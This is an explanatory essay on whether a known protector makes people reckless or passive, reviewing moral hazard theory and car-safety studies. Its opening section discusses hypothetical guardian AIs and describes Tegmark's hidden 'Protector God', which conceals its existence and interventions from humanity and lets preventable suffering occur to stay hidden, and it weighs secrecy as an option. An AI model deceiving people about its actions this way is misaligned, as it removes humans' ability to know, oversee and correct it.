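# Do people become reckless or passive when they know a protector stands behind them?

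## The claim that a known guardian would weaken people

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, and researchers have since looked for similar behaviour in drivers of safer cars, banks with state guarantees, families on guaranteed incomes and closely supervised children. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have raised the same worry about a guardian, a powerful and benevolent AI that engineers might one day build to protect humanity from serious harm. People who knew about it might take foolish risks because they expected it to rescue them, or stop making an effort because they expected it to take care of things. If so, the guardian might do more good by keeping its existence secret.

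No such guardian exists, so the evidence has to come from protectors that are weaker, make mistakes and often want something in return.

### Two dangers of strong help

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sees two dangers in having a helper far more intelligent than the person helped. On his account, a person who plans and works steers her own future towards what she prefers, and a helper steers it in roughly the same direction. Human helpers cannot foresee every connection between her actions and their results, so they leave plenty for her to do. A far more intelligent helper might leave much less. Its help might be strong enough to cut the link between her choices and the outcome, or she might believe the help to be so reliable that it "takes off the psychological pressure to use your own strength".

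A school exam can illustrate both the effect of being protected and the effect of believing it. If someone has secretly arranged for a student to pass whatever she writes, her work no longer decides the result, but she may still study until midnight and never find out. If she believes the school fails nobody, she may stop studying, and she is just as likely to stop if the school dropped that policy last year and she hasn't heard.

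The student's knowledge of her benefactor affects only whether she slackens. The link between her choices and what happens to her is severed even if she never hears of the benefactor. The case for keeping a guardian secret therefore rests on the effects of belief, and secrecy does nothing for someone who minds that her choices have stopped counting. Yudkowsky finds the severed link the more interesting problem. He works through it with an example about money, proposes stable and understandable rules as a less harmful kind of help, and has little faith in protectors who lie about whether they will step in.

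He offers little evidence that a known guardian would make people slacken. He says that some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong, and that heirs to a hundred-million-dollar trust fund have things they could do but not enough reason to do them. He cites no study, and he acknowledges that a lot depends on genes as well as upbringing. He also notes that human parents cannot predict the future or manage their children in fine detail, as a superhuman helper might.

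### A guardian that hides and one that everybody knows

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), describes both an open guardian and a hidden one. The open one, the Benevolent Dictator, is a single AI that everyone knows runs the world. It forbids people to harm one another, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and it has ended disease, poverty and crime. Many people find their lives pleasant but meaningless. They can climb rocks or rediscover scientific laws, but they know the AI already has the answers and will provide any useful invention on request.

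Tegmark's Protector God is about as powerful but mostly lets people run their own affairs. It intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in control. Conn (2017) writes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, that it hides "well enough that many humans even doubt the AI's existence". Tegmark suggests that if it had existed in the 1930s, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. If an accidental nuclear war threatened, it would prevent the war in a way that people put down to luck. To stay hidden, the AI must let some preventable suffering happen. Tegmark compares it with the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who had warning of German submarine attacks but acted in only a fraction of the cases. People are also limited to technology they can reinvent and understand for themselves, with a few hints.

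Tegmark's reason for hiding the AI is that people are happier when they feel in charge and find a purpose in their lives. He does not argue that secrecy keeps them vigorous, or that they would otherwise drive faster or start wars. The two scenarios also differ in more than whether people know about the AI. The dictator supplies everything, makes the rules and punishes offenders, while the hidden god leaves most of the work and decisions to humans. If people under the dictator are listless, the cause may be that they have nothing left to do, in which case telling people about the hidden god might change little. A fair comparison would hold the amount of help constant and vary only whether people know of it.

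Tegmark mentions a scenario closer to this, the AI Nanny of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which he says resembles the Protector God except that it doesn't hide. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people surpass apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a great many robots. Its built-in goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened this work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would also have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years; a nanny, Goertzel explains, watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. He expects a "singularity", a runaway advance of machine intelligence,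 and wants the nanny to give humanity time to work out how to bring it about safely.

Goertzel's plan therefore assumes the opposite of what critics of known protection fear. It works only if people keep doing hard research for up to two centuries while a protector they know about keeps them safe, healthy and well supplied. Goertzel answers more than a dozen objections, about feasibility, abuse of power and goals that go astray, but none is that people might become passive under the Nanny's care. The closest is that the 200 years might pass with the hard problems unsolved, in which case he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. Goertzel's *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) also allows for a Nanny that holds off the singularity forever, which would remove the deadline. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports a different objection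 from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in building a fully "Friendly" AI. Their objection doesn't address how people would behave if such a Nanny were built.

### Moral hazard, risk compensation, recklessness and passivity

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will cover the loss, as when a driver buys the full damage waiver on a hire car and then squeezes it into a tight parking space. In risk compensation, people take less care because a safety measure has made the activity less dangerous. For example, a driver might fit winter tyres and then take icy bends faster, even though she still bears the harm from a crash. Hedlund (2000) describes the theory as the hypothesis that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. When the safety measure is a regulation, the reaction is also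 called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars would exchange some of the safety for more intense driving. A guardian could provoke both moral hazard and risk compensation, since it might make disasters rarer and also compensate people for the losses from those that still happened.

Neither reaction means that people have stopped caring. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), a paper on medicine that prevents HIV infection, distinguishes risk compensation from disinhibition, the loss of restraint seen in a drunk person who no longer cares what happens. Someone who compensates still cares, but she accepts a certain level of perceived risk for the sake of what an activity gives her, and when the risk falls she can do more of it. People make similar trade-offs in ordinary life. *Safety at Any Price?* (1977), an article in the magazine *Regulation*,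 gives the examples that people do not always buy the safest ladder, that they drive small cars, and that they live in cities.

Recklessness, more narrowly, means taking risks that are not worth taking once everybody's losses are counted. Suppose a builder can save €200 by digging without checking for cables, with a one in a hundred chance of cutting off a street's electricity at a cost of €50,000. The expected loss is €500, which is more than he saves, so the dig is reckless no matter who pays. The builder has good reason to check if he has to pay for the damage, but he may not bother if the city pays, in which case moral hazard has produced recklessness.

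Passivity is reduced effort, initiative or skill in someone who expects another party to secure the outcome. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* (2020) gives a hypothetical example. Search engines may be able to detect signs of illness in what people type. If a company announced that it was doing this, users might assume they would be warned if they needed to be, and put off seeing a doctor. That assumption would be unsafe, because only around 16% of users had searched for symptoms before their diagnosis, and a program can do little for people who never search for symptoms. The proposed remedy is to tell users when the service cannot screen them. The harm in this example comes from overestimating how much the service can detect, and more openness would reduce it.

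### When more risk-taking is a gain

Protection can encourage people to take worthwhile risks that they would avoid if they had to bear the whole loss themselves. In 2003 France began providing unemployment benefits to jobless people who were starting companies, so that they would lose less if the company failed. Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, found that the reform significantly increased the number of new firms. These firms started out smaller than those founded before the reform, but their survival, productivity and employment growth were similar. If the insurance had mainly attracted people with bad ideas and little to lose, the new firms should have done worse.

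Hombert and colleagues also found that jobs in the new firms displaced jobs in established ones almost one for one, so the country got more founders but not many more jobs. According to HEC Stories' *Does Unemployment Insurance Stimulate Entrepreneurship?*, a summary from a French business school, the new companies were generally more productive than existing ones of the same size, which would make the exchange worthwhile.

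The founders took more risk under protection, and they were neither reckless nor passive. If people under a guardian sailed more oceans or left more safe jobs, that alone would not show that the guardian had weakened them. We would also need to know what losses the extra risks caused, who bore them, and what else came of the risks.

### Four steps that evidence can test

The argument that a known guardian would weaken people, and had therefore better hide, has four steps:

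1. People change their behaviour when they know that someone protects them.
2. The change is large enough to matter.
3. It carries over from limited and fallible protectors to a guardian.
4. Hiding the guardian would prevent it.

The argument needs all four steps to be true. Someone who thought each step was 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the whole argument at about 40%.

The usual measure of size is the offset, the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that changed behaviour destroys:

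offset = 1 − (actual benefit ÷ expected benefit)

If engineers expect a new crash barrier to save 100 lives a year, and it saves 70 because people drive faster past it, the offset is 30%. At 100% the barrier saves no lives, and above 100% it does harm. By the same measure, a known guardian is safer than no guardian as long as the offset is below 100%. But if the alternative is a hidden guardian of equal strength, even a small offset is a reason to favour secrecy, to be weighed against the harms of hiding, such as the preventable suffering in Tegmark's scenario.

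Economists can use theory to predict how a person who weighs gains against losses would respond to more protection, even from a protector that nobody has yet met. Theory is better for predicting the direction of a change than its size. To estimate the size, researchers use records of crashes, bank failures and benefit claims, which cover large numbers of people facing real stakes. But people often choose their own protection, which complicates comparisons. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) uses Israeli police records to study its question. If careful drivers tend to buy cars with safety systems, a simple comparison of that kind could miss a real increase in speeding. Natural experiments partly avoid this problem, because a change in the law, like the French reform, alters protection for some people and not others.

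In a trial, researchers assign protection at random. Both groups then include careful and careless people, so a later difference between the groups is good evidence that the protection caused it. But researchers can't assign a guardian at random. They can offer only limited help, often for a limited time, and people who know the help will end have reasons to stay in practice that a permanent guardian would remove.

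Comparing open and hidden guardians requires changing what people believe while the real danger stays the same, which experimenters can do in a laboratory. They can also detect reactions that participants would not report. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, attached an eye tracker to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants in helmets scored higher on measures of risk-taking and sensation-seeking, although the tasks held no danger that a helmet could reduce. They thought the helmet was a mount for the tracker, so the result concerns cues of safety more than known protection. A score on a laboratory task also differs greatly from a decision with a life at stake.

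Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about a guardian, but the answers show only what people believe and what they say they would do, which may differ from what they do. Surveys also don't establish which way the cause runs. If passive people tend to trust powerful protectors, the trust may have made them passive, or feeling helpless may have led them to look for a protector.

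## Theory: how protection changes the amount of care people take

Economists assume that taking care uses money or time, or causes inconvenience. A cyclist who slows down at every junction arrives later, and a householder who wants a clean chimney has to pay the sweep. In this view, people add precautions until the next one would burden them more than the losses it would spare them. If someone else shields them from those losses, they gain less from each precaution, so economists expect them to take less care.

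### A model with one person and one protector

Suppose a person chooses an amount of care, e, and each unit costs her k. Her chance of an accident is p(e), which falls as e rises. An accident costs her L, but with probability q a protector steps in and removes the loss. She chooses the e that makes her expected cost as small as possible:

expected cost = (1 − q) × L × p(e) + k × e

The first part is the harm she expects to suffer, and the second is what she spends on care. Let L be 100 and k be 5. The answer then depends on the shape of p(e), which describes how well care works.

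Suppose that an accident would cost a person 100, that each unit of care costs her 5, and that her chance of an accident is p(e) = exp(−e), where e is the amount of care she takes. Each unit of care then removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Without a protector, she adds care until her chance of an accident falls to 5%, where a little more care would cost as much as it saved. If a protector removes the loss half the time, an accident costs her 50 on average, and she stops adding care at 10%. She has twice as many accidents, but the protector rescues her from half of them, so her expected loss is still 5. It would have fallen to 2.5 if she had taken as much care as before, so the offset is 100%, meaning that her reduced care cancels the whole reduction in expected loss. She still gains, because her spending on care falls from 15 to 11.5.

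Each extra unit of care might instead remove a smaller share of the remaining risk. If p(e) = 1/(1 + e), the first unit removes half the risk, the second a third of what is left, and the third a quarter of what is left after that. The same protector then cuts her expected harm from 22.4 to 15.8, a fall of 29%. An engineer who ignored her behaviour would have expected a fall of 50%, so the offset is 41%.

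Care can also become more effective as she takes more of it. If p(e) = (1 − e/10)², each unit removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before, and ten units remove it entirely. Protection then leads her to stop well short of the point where care is most effective, and her expected harm doubles.

| Chance of an accident, p(e) | Care without and with the protector | Accident chance | Expected harm | Offset |
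|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−e) | 3.0 → 2.3 | 5% → 10% | 5 → 5 | 100% |
| 1/(1 + e) | 3.5 → 2.2 | 22.4% → 31.6% | 22.4 → 15.8 | 41% |
| (1 − e/10)² | 7.5 → 5.0 | 6.25% → 25% | 6.25 → 12.5 | 300% |

Every row has the same stakes, price of care and protector. She takes less care in all of them, but the offset ranges from 41% to 300%, depending on a curve that researchers seldom know.

Even the direction of the change is less certain than the model suggests. Arnott and Stiglitz (1988), in *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard*, found that effort need not move steadily in one direction as the terms of an insurance policy change, and that it can jump. Jumps occur easily when people must take a precaution in full or not at all. Suppose a sprinkler system costs a warehouse owner 12 a year and cuts the chance of a fire from 30% to 10%, and a fire costs 100. With q at 0.3, the sprinklers save him 14,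 so he keeps them, and his expected harm falls from 10 without a protector to 7. With q at 0.5, they save him only 10, so he gets rid of them, and his expected harm rises to 15. A study of only the weaker protector would find no offset.

Protection can also give people more to lose. If the person in the model had 200 at stake instead of 100, and a protector removed the loss half the time, she would take as much care as she did with 100 at stake and without a protector.

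### Losses that disappear and losses that someone else pays

The protector in the model can be a safety device or an insurer, so the model covers both risk compensation and moral hazard. The protected person makes the same calculation in both cases, but the consequences for everyone else differ.

On the same exponential curve, if an insurer pays half of her losses, the total loss from accidents rises from 5 to 10, while she saves only 3.5 on care. Together she and the insurer are 1.5 worse off, leaving aside the value of her peace of mind. That makes her reckless, like the builder who doesn't check for cables because the city pays. (Bank owners have a stronger version of this incentive, since they keep the winnings if a gamble succeeds.) But if a rescuer can undo half the accidents at no cost to anybody, no insurer loses money, and it is sensible for her to take less care. People whose guardian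 could repair harm at little expense might therefore have many more accidents without having become reckless.

### Hidden action

The economist Kenneth Arrow brought moral hazard into modern economics in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Ideally, he wrote, an insured event would be outside the insured person's control, but in practice it never quite is. Carelessness affects the chance of a house fire, and a patient's bills depend on the choice of doctor and the patient's willingness to use medical services. Arrow nevertheless called the case for insurance "overwhelming" and treated moral hazard as one of its practical limits. *From neoclassical theory to mainstream modeling*, a history of the idea, describes moral hazard as a peripheral part of Arrow's article that only later moved to the core of economics.

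In a 1968 reply to Arrow, Mark Pauly argued that patients who use more medical care when insurance makes it cheaper are behaving rationally, not immorally.

The insurer's difficulty is that it can't see how careful its customers are. If it could, it might offer the person in the exponential example half cover on condition that she took as much care as before. She would spend 15 on care and expect to suffer 2.5 in harm, a total of 17.5. Without cover her total would be 20, so she would accept, and the offset would be zero. She would prefer half cover without the condition, which would bring her total down to 16.5, but the insurer wouldn't need to offer it.

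When insurers cannot observe how customers behave, they usually leave part of the loss with the customer. Arrow's example is coinsurance, in which patients pay a share of their bills. An insurer can also rely on someone closer to the patient, such as the doctor who certifies that a treatment is necessary. Arrow described this doctor as a controlling agent for the insurance company, though a far from perfect one, since doctors may prescribe more for convenience or to please their patients. Bengt Holmström generalised the point in 1979, showing that any additional signal that carries information about effort, even a noisy one, can usually improve a contract.

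Prices can encourage care, as conditions can. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. A lock on the door is self-protection, and keeping jewellery in a bank vault so that burglars find little is self-insurance. Bought insurance tends to replace self-insurance, but it can either discourage or encourage self-protection.

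The blog Healthcare Economist gives the fair price of cover as π = p(e)/(1 − p(e)), the amount a customer pays if nothing goes wrong for each net euro she receives if something does. At a 2% chance of burglary, €100,000 of cover costs about €2,040, and at 1% it costs about €1,010. If the insurer can see her lock and prices the policy accordingly, a lock that halves the chance saves her over €1,000 a year. Insurance may even make her more willing to buy the lock. Without insurance, if she buys a lock and is burgled anyway, she loses both the jewellery and the price of the lock, which may put her off if she mainly fears the worst case. But if the insurer can't see the lock, buying one doesn't lower her premium, and Ehrlich and Becker expected moral hazard to be the usual result.

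A guardian with access to the world's surveillance systems, like Goertzel's Nanny, would see far more than any insurer. It could charge for carelessness or make its help conditional on care, so hidden action might be a much smaller problem. But such conditions affect behavior only if people believe the protector would let them suffer for being careless.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan took up this problem of belief in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975). In a post on Econlib, an economics website, the writer says he has friends who have prepared much less well for old age than he has. Suppose, similarly, that a woman has a friend who can either save for his retirement, which costs him 3, or spend the money. If he doesn't save, she can support him, which costs her 4, or leave him in poverty. His poverty would be as bad for him as losing 10 and, because she is fond of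 him, as bad for her as losing 8.

| What he does | What she does | Her result | His result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves | Has no need to help | 0 | −3 |
| Doesn't save | Supports him | −4 | 0 |
| Doesn't save | Refuses | −8 | −10 |

Even if she warns him for years that she won't pay, she will pay once he is old and has no savings, because refusing would leave her at −8 and supporting him would leave her at −4. He can work this out in advance, so he spends the money. Together they lose 4, but they would have lost only 3 if he had saved. Inspecting his bank statements every month wouldn't change the result, because his action was never hidden. Buchanan called this kind of dilemma passive. In the active kind, the Samaritan prefers to help no matter what the other person does, so her threat to refuse is even less credible.

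One way out is to refuse once and let others see it. The economist Alain Marciano, writing in ProMarket, stresses the role of "strategic courage" in Buchanan's essay. If the woman has several friends, refusing the first leaves her 4 worse off than supporting him would, but each friend who then decides to save leaves her 4 better off. She breaks even with one such friend and gains with two. The more a helper cares, the harder it is to teach this lesson. If his poverty were as bad for her as losing 20, refusing would leave her 16 worse off than supporting him, and she would need four such friends to break even.

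A guardian built to care about people would be in a more extreme version of her position. It might let someone's business fail as a warning to others, but it could hardly allow a nuclear war for that purpose. Its builders might set in advance what it would refuse to do, as with Yudkowsky's stable rules, but people would then have to believe that the rules would hold in an emergency.

### Risk homeostasis

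The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim about the size of this effect. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. According to Hoyes et al. in *Risk homeostasis theory*, the target depends on the advantages and disadvantages of cautious and dangerous behaviour, so the theory doesn't require anyone to enjoy danger for its own sake.

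The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) illustrates the theory with a cigarette that is half as deadly. In this example, smokers smoke twice as much, fewer quit, and more non-smokers start. But people then cut down on other unhealthy habits, and the overall death rate from their lifestyles stays about the same.

In Wilde's theory, drivers regulate risk much as a thermostat regulates temperature. They compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept, and speed up or slow down to close the gap. Their combined actions produce the year's accidents, which in turn affect how dangerous drivers think the roads are. A safer road lowers the accident rate until drivers notice and take less care. The rate falls permanently only if drivers accept less risk, so Wilde favoured rewards for accident-free work and driving over better engineering.

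The exponential curve in the care model gives the same result more simply. The expected harm always settles at k, the price of a unit of care, whatever the values of L and q. Better protection therefore leaves it unchanged, while halving the price of care halves it. This holds only for that curve, whereas Wilde proposed full offset as a general law.

He found some support in Sweden's and Iceland's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend, and he concluded that drivers had been extra careful until they found the risks smaller than they had feared. The episode is good evidence that perceived danger affects care, but it doesn't show that people restore one fixed level of risk after every change.

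Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety criticized the theory in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis* (1998). They pointed out that individual drivers get no signal, like the one a thermostat sends to a furnace, that the national accident rate has dropped and it is time to take more risk. Wilde had argued that American road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, although deaths per kilometre fell to about a ninth of their earlier level. O'Neill and Williams replied that deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% after that. They also thought it absurd that the owner of a new car with airbags would drive recklessly to return to his old risk of injury, without caring whether he damaged the car.

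The theory is also unclear about what stays constant. The ILO Encyclopaedia applies it both to accidents per hour on the road and to accidents per head of population. If people spend more hours driving, as they did over the twentieth century, the two rates can't both stay the same.

The thermostat theory complicates the argument about a guardian, because if people respond to the accidents they see around them, they will grow less careful even under a hidden guardian once they notice that disasters have become rare. The theory allows a lasting gap between actual and target risk only where people consistently misjudge the danger. To keep people careful, a hidden guardian would therefore have to keep them afraid of disasters that hardly ever happened. This would be easier with nuclear war than with road accidents, because people can learn little about the true risk of nuclear war from a quiet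 decade.

### A measure that allows any response

Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, proposed a way to record people's responses without assuming a cause. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) he wrote:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers would predict if nobody altered their behaviour. The feedback from behaviour, f, is the offset with the sign reversed, so f = −0.3 means an offset of 30%. Wilde's theory requires f = −1 in every case. Evans objected to the term "risk compensation" because it names a cause before anyone has established one and leaves out the cases where people respond by becoming safer.

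On private roads, Evans and a colleague asked drivers in a stationary car to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Giving the stationary car more acceleration could have added half a second to the drivers' safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. This used up about three-quarters of the possible gain, which puts f at roughly −0.74.

Painted pedestrian crossings are an example of a value below −1. Over five years, drivers hit 177 people on 400 painted crossings and 31 on 400 unpainted ones. Painted crossings had more users, but the rate per user was still about double. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians believe they were better protected than they were, since drivers did nothing to make them safer. But planners may have painted the more dangerous crossings, and this comparison can't rule that out.

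In his review of 24 such comparisons, values of f fell in every range. Some safety measures did harm, and some may have worked better than expected. He considered this enough to dismiss risk homeostasis. He also noted that deaths per mile on some American rural roads were more than nine times those on urban motorways, which is hard to reconcile with drivers holding their risk steady. He conceded that people might keep some inner feeling of safety constant, but thought this would be a different theory and should have a different name.

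Evans was almost as doubtful about models like the one at the start of this section. He could not picture a drunk driver choosing his speed to get home at 1:42 a.m. rather than 1:45, and he cited a survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants had no destination and were driving around to keep cool. People who aren't trying to save time won't trade safety for it. Some of this is compatible with the model, since people may learn habits that respond to consequences without calculating them, but the model gives little reason to expect people to adjust precisely to small or distant risks.

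Evans seemed to think that whether drivers respond to a safety change depends on whether they can feel it. Better brakes, tyres and headlights alter the task of driving from one moment to the next, and he expected drivers to offset part of the benefit. Belts and airbags matter only in a crash, which is so unlikely and abstract that making it less deadly hardly affects how people drive. He knew of no measurable response to changes that drivers couldn't see, such as beams inside car doors. O'Neill and Williams similarly distinguished features that give a driver immediate feedback from those that only reduce injury. On this account, people might respond much more to a protector that helped whenever they made a mistake than to one that only prevented rare catastrophes, even if they knew equally well about both.

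Evans offered these patterns as guidance for predicting f. He thought the only way to find its actual value was to introduce a safety measure and then, usually with great difficulty, measure what people did.

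## Accident records: what happened after cars were made safer

In the second half of the 1960s, new federal rules in the United States required carmakers to fit seat belts for every occupant. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the other main devices: padded instrument panels, dual brakes, windscreens that were harder to penetrate, and steering columns that absorbed energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that about 20% more people would have died each year without these devices. Sam Peltzman looked for this reduction in deaths in the records and couldn't find it.

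### Peltzman's predicted and actual deaths

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman related the American death rate to economic and other conditions that change from year to year, and used this relation to predict what the rate would have been without safety rules for carmakers. The actual rate was about the same as his prediction, an offset of about 100%. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

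Total deaths had barely changed, but the yearly figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, while more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman thought drivers had traded safety for more intense driving, as his theory predicted. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so a rise in pedestrian deaths after cars become safer is a sign that drivers have changed their behaviour. Some of the extra risk would also be reckless, because drivers would be endangering other people to save a few minutes.

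Critics attacked the prediction because the whole result depended on it. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations for the yearly figures were unstable when reconstructed, which made them useless for forecasting. The results of his comparisons between states also conflicted with the yearly figures on important factors.

In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), the injury epidemiologist Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman had included motorcyclists in the deaths of people outside cars. If more people take up motorcycling, more of them will die however carefully car drivers behave. When Robertson changed the model to allow for this and dropped some of Peltzman's indirect measures, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths, with no effect on pedestrians.

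Robertson later used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), he estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Cars built to the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. He adjusted for vehicle type and age, but that may not remove every difference between their drivers.

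Economists who stayed closer to Peltzman's approach also did not find a full offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour in yearly data, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Because similar methods have produced estimates ranging from almost no offset to a nearly complete one, they can't settle its size, but the later results make Peltzman's 100% look unlikely.

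### What Peltzman claimed

Peltzman's theory allowed the offset to be partial. Cafe Hayek's *What Peltzman Found* (2006) explains that he treated the effect on the number of deaths as an empirical question. His wording also varied, and in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a version for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, he wrote only that the evidence was broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

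Chris Strong interviewed Sam Peltzman in 2016 for the business school magazine Chicago Booth Review. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it, but he thought it had given a provocative answer to a well-posed question. He said his critics accepted that drivers respond to safer cars and disagreed about how much. He had never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt, and he called the idea that he opposed them ridiculous.

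### Seat-belt laws

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts gave researchers a better comparison, because states adopted them at different times. New York passed the first in 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. A recession or a new generation of safer cars affects the whole country at once, so it can't easily explain why deaths fell in the states that had just passed a law.

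Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, including rates of seat belt use recorded mostly by observers at road junctions. "Primary" laws, which let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised use by about 22 percentage points. "Secondary" laws, which let the police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, raised it by about 11.

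When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer deaths in cars. When they considered only the changes in use that belt laws had produced, the estimated benefit roughly doubled. The data had at first seemed to support Peltzman, because more people died, both inside and outside cars, where more people wore belts. But people may buckle up because their roads are dangerous. Garbacz, who had found little offset in 1985, reported in the early 1990s that belt use went with more deaths, and Cohen and Einav think he was probably misled in the same way.

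"The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities" estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. Because this estimate is based on actual deaths, it already accounts for any extra risk that belted drivers took with their own lives. The paper found no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

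Their result does not rule out an effect. About 35,000 people a year died in vehicles and about 5,000 outside them, and the smaller number makes the estimate for deaths outside vehicles noisier. On a rough calculation from their figures, extra deaths outside cars could have offset up to a fifth of the lives saved inside them in one version of their equation, and up to two-fifths in another. It would be hard to reconcile either version with extra deaths offsetting all the lives saved.

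Cohen and Einav did get one contrary result. When they related deaths directly to the laws, one version of their equation showed deaths outside cars rising by more than 8% after a primary law. The rise disappeared in another version. Because they found no such effect from belt use itself, they thought something else must have caused the rise, but they did not explain what.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary laws. Primary laws reduced deaths in vehicles by 5 to 9%. The benefit of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. The main estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. But in estimates that gave populous states more weight, moving from a secondary to a primary law was associated with significantly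 more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. There is therefore strong evidence against a large offset, but weaker evidence against any offset at all.

### Airbags, antilock brakes and racing cars

Car buyers, unlike people subject to a belt law, often choose whether to have a safety device. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied individual drivers when airbags and antilock brakes were not yet in every car. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire these devices, which would distort a simple comparison of drivers with and without them.

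The study found that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. It took this to suggest that drivers had exchanged the added safety for speedier trips. By Leonard Evans's distinction, that is more plausible for antilock brakes, which drivers can feel, than for airbags. The finding would look the same if the early devices had simply protected people less well than engineers expected. (A trial with taxis in Munich, which belongs with the experiments in the next section, recorded how people drove with antilock brakes.)

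Racing drivers may respond more strongly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties unchanged, the same full offset that Peltzman reported for ordinary traffic. The response was larger when the analysis covered only changes in how likely an accident was to kill the driver. Racing drivers may crash often enough to think about this kind of protection, which might explain why they responded to it when Evans expected hardly any response.

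### Hedlund's four conditions

James Hedlund's 2000 paper helps explain why a racing driver and a commuter might react differently. He expected little or no compensation unless people notice the safety measure, are affected by it, have a motive to change their behavior, and are able to change it.

Evans's door beams don't meet the first of the four conditions, because drivers don't notice them. A driver knows about his seat belt, but after a week he may no longer feel it. Even a driver who feels much safer has no reason to speed if he is early for work, and he can't speed if he is stuck in traffic. The Formula One driver meets all four conditions on every lap. He knows exactly what has changed in his car and how it affects him, he wins by going faster, and he can choose to brake later.

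The conditions help predict where people will respond to protection, but not how much. They also suggest that a guardian's effect would depend on whom it protected. Even if everyone knew about the guardian, very few people could make a nuclear war more likely, however safe they felt. Those who could, such as heads of government and generals, have motives and powers that ordinary drivers lack, so a small average response among drivers is weak evidence of how these leaders would respond.

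### Separating behaviour from trends and buyers

Measuring what a safety rule achieved requires estimating what would have happened without it, and roads were becoming safer long before the 1960s. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that the American fatality rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. If one researcher expects a fall of 3% a year without new rules and another expects 2%, their predictions differ by about 10% after ten years. The engineers in Peltzman's day expected the devices to cut deaths by about 17% (from 120 to 100), so choosing the wrong trend could hide more than half of that benefit or falsely add as much.

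Robertson later estimated that federal and state policies had saved 5.8 million lives between 1968 and 2015. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reports that this was almost ten times an earlier government estimate for a similar period, and that Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thought it far too high. Robertson's figure implies that without the policies hundreds of thousands of Americans would have died on the roads each year in recent years, so he attributes little of the improvement in roads and cars to other causes. Peltzman assumes nearly the opposite in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* (2007), where he argues that unregulated progress often achieves what a regulation was meant to, only more slowly and quietly.

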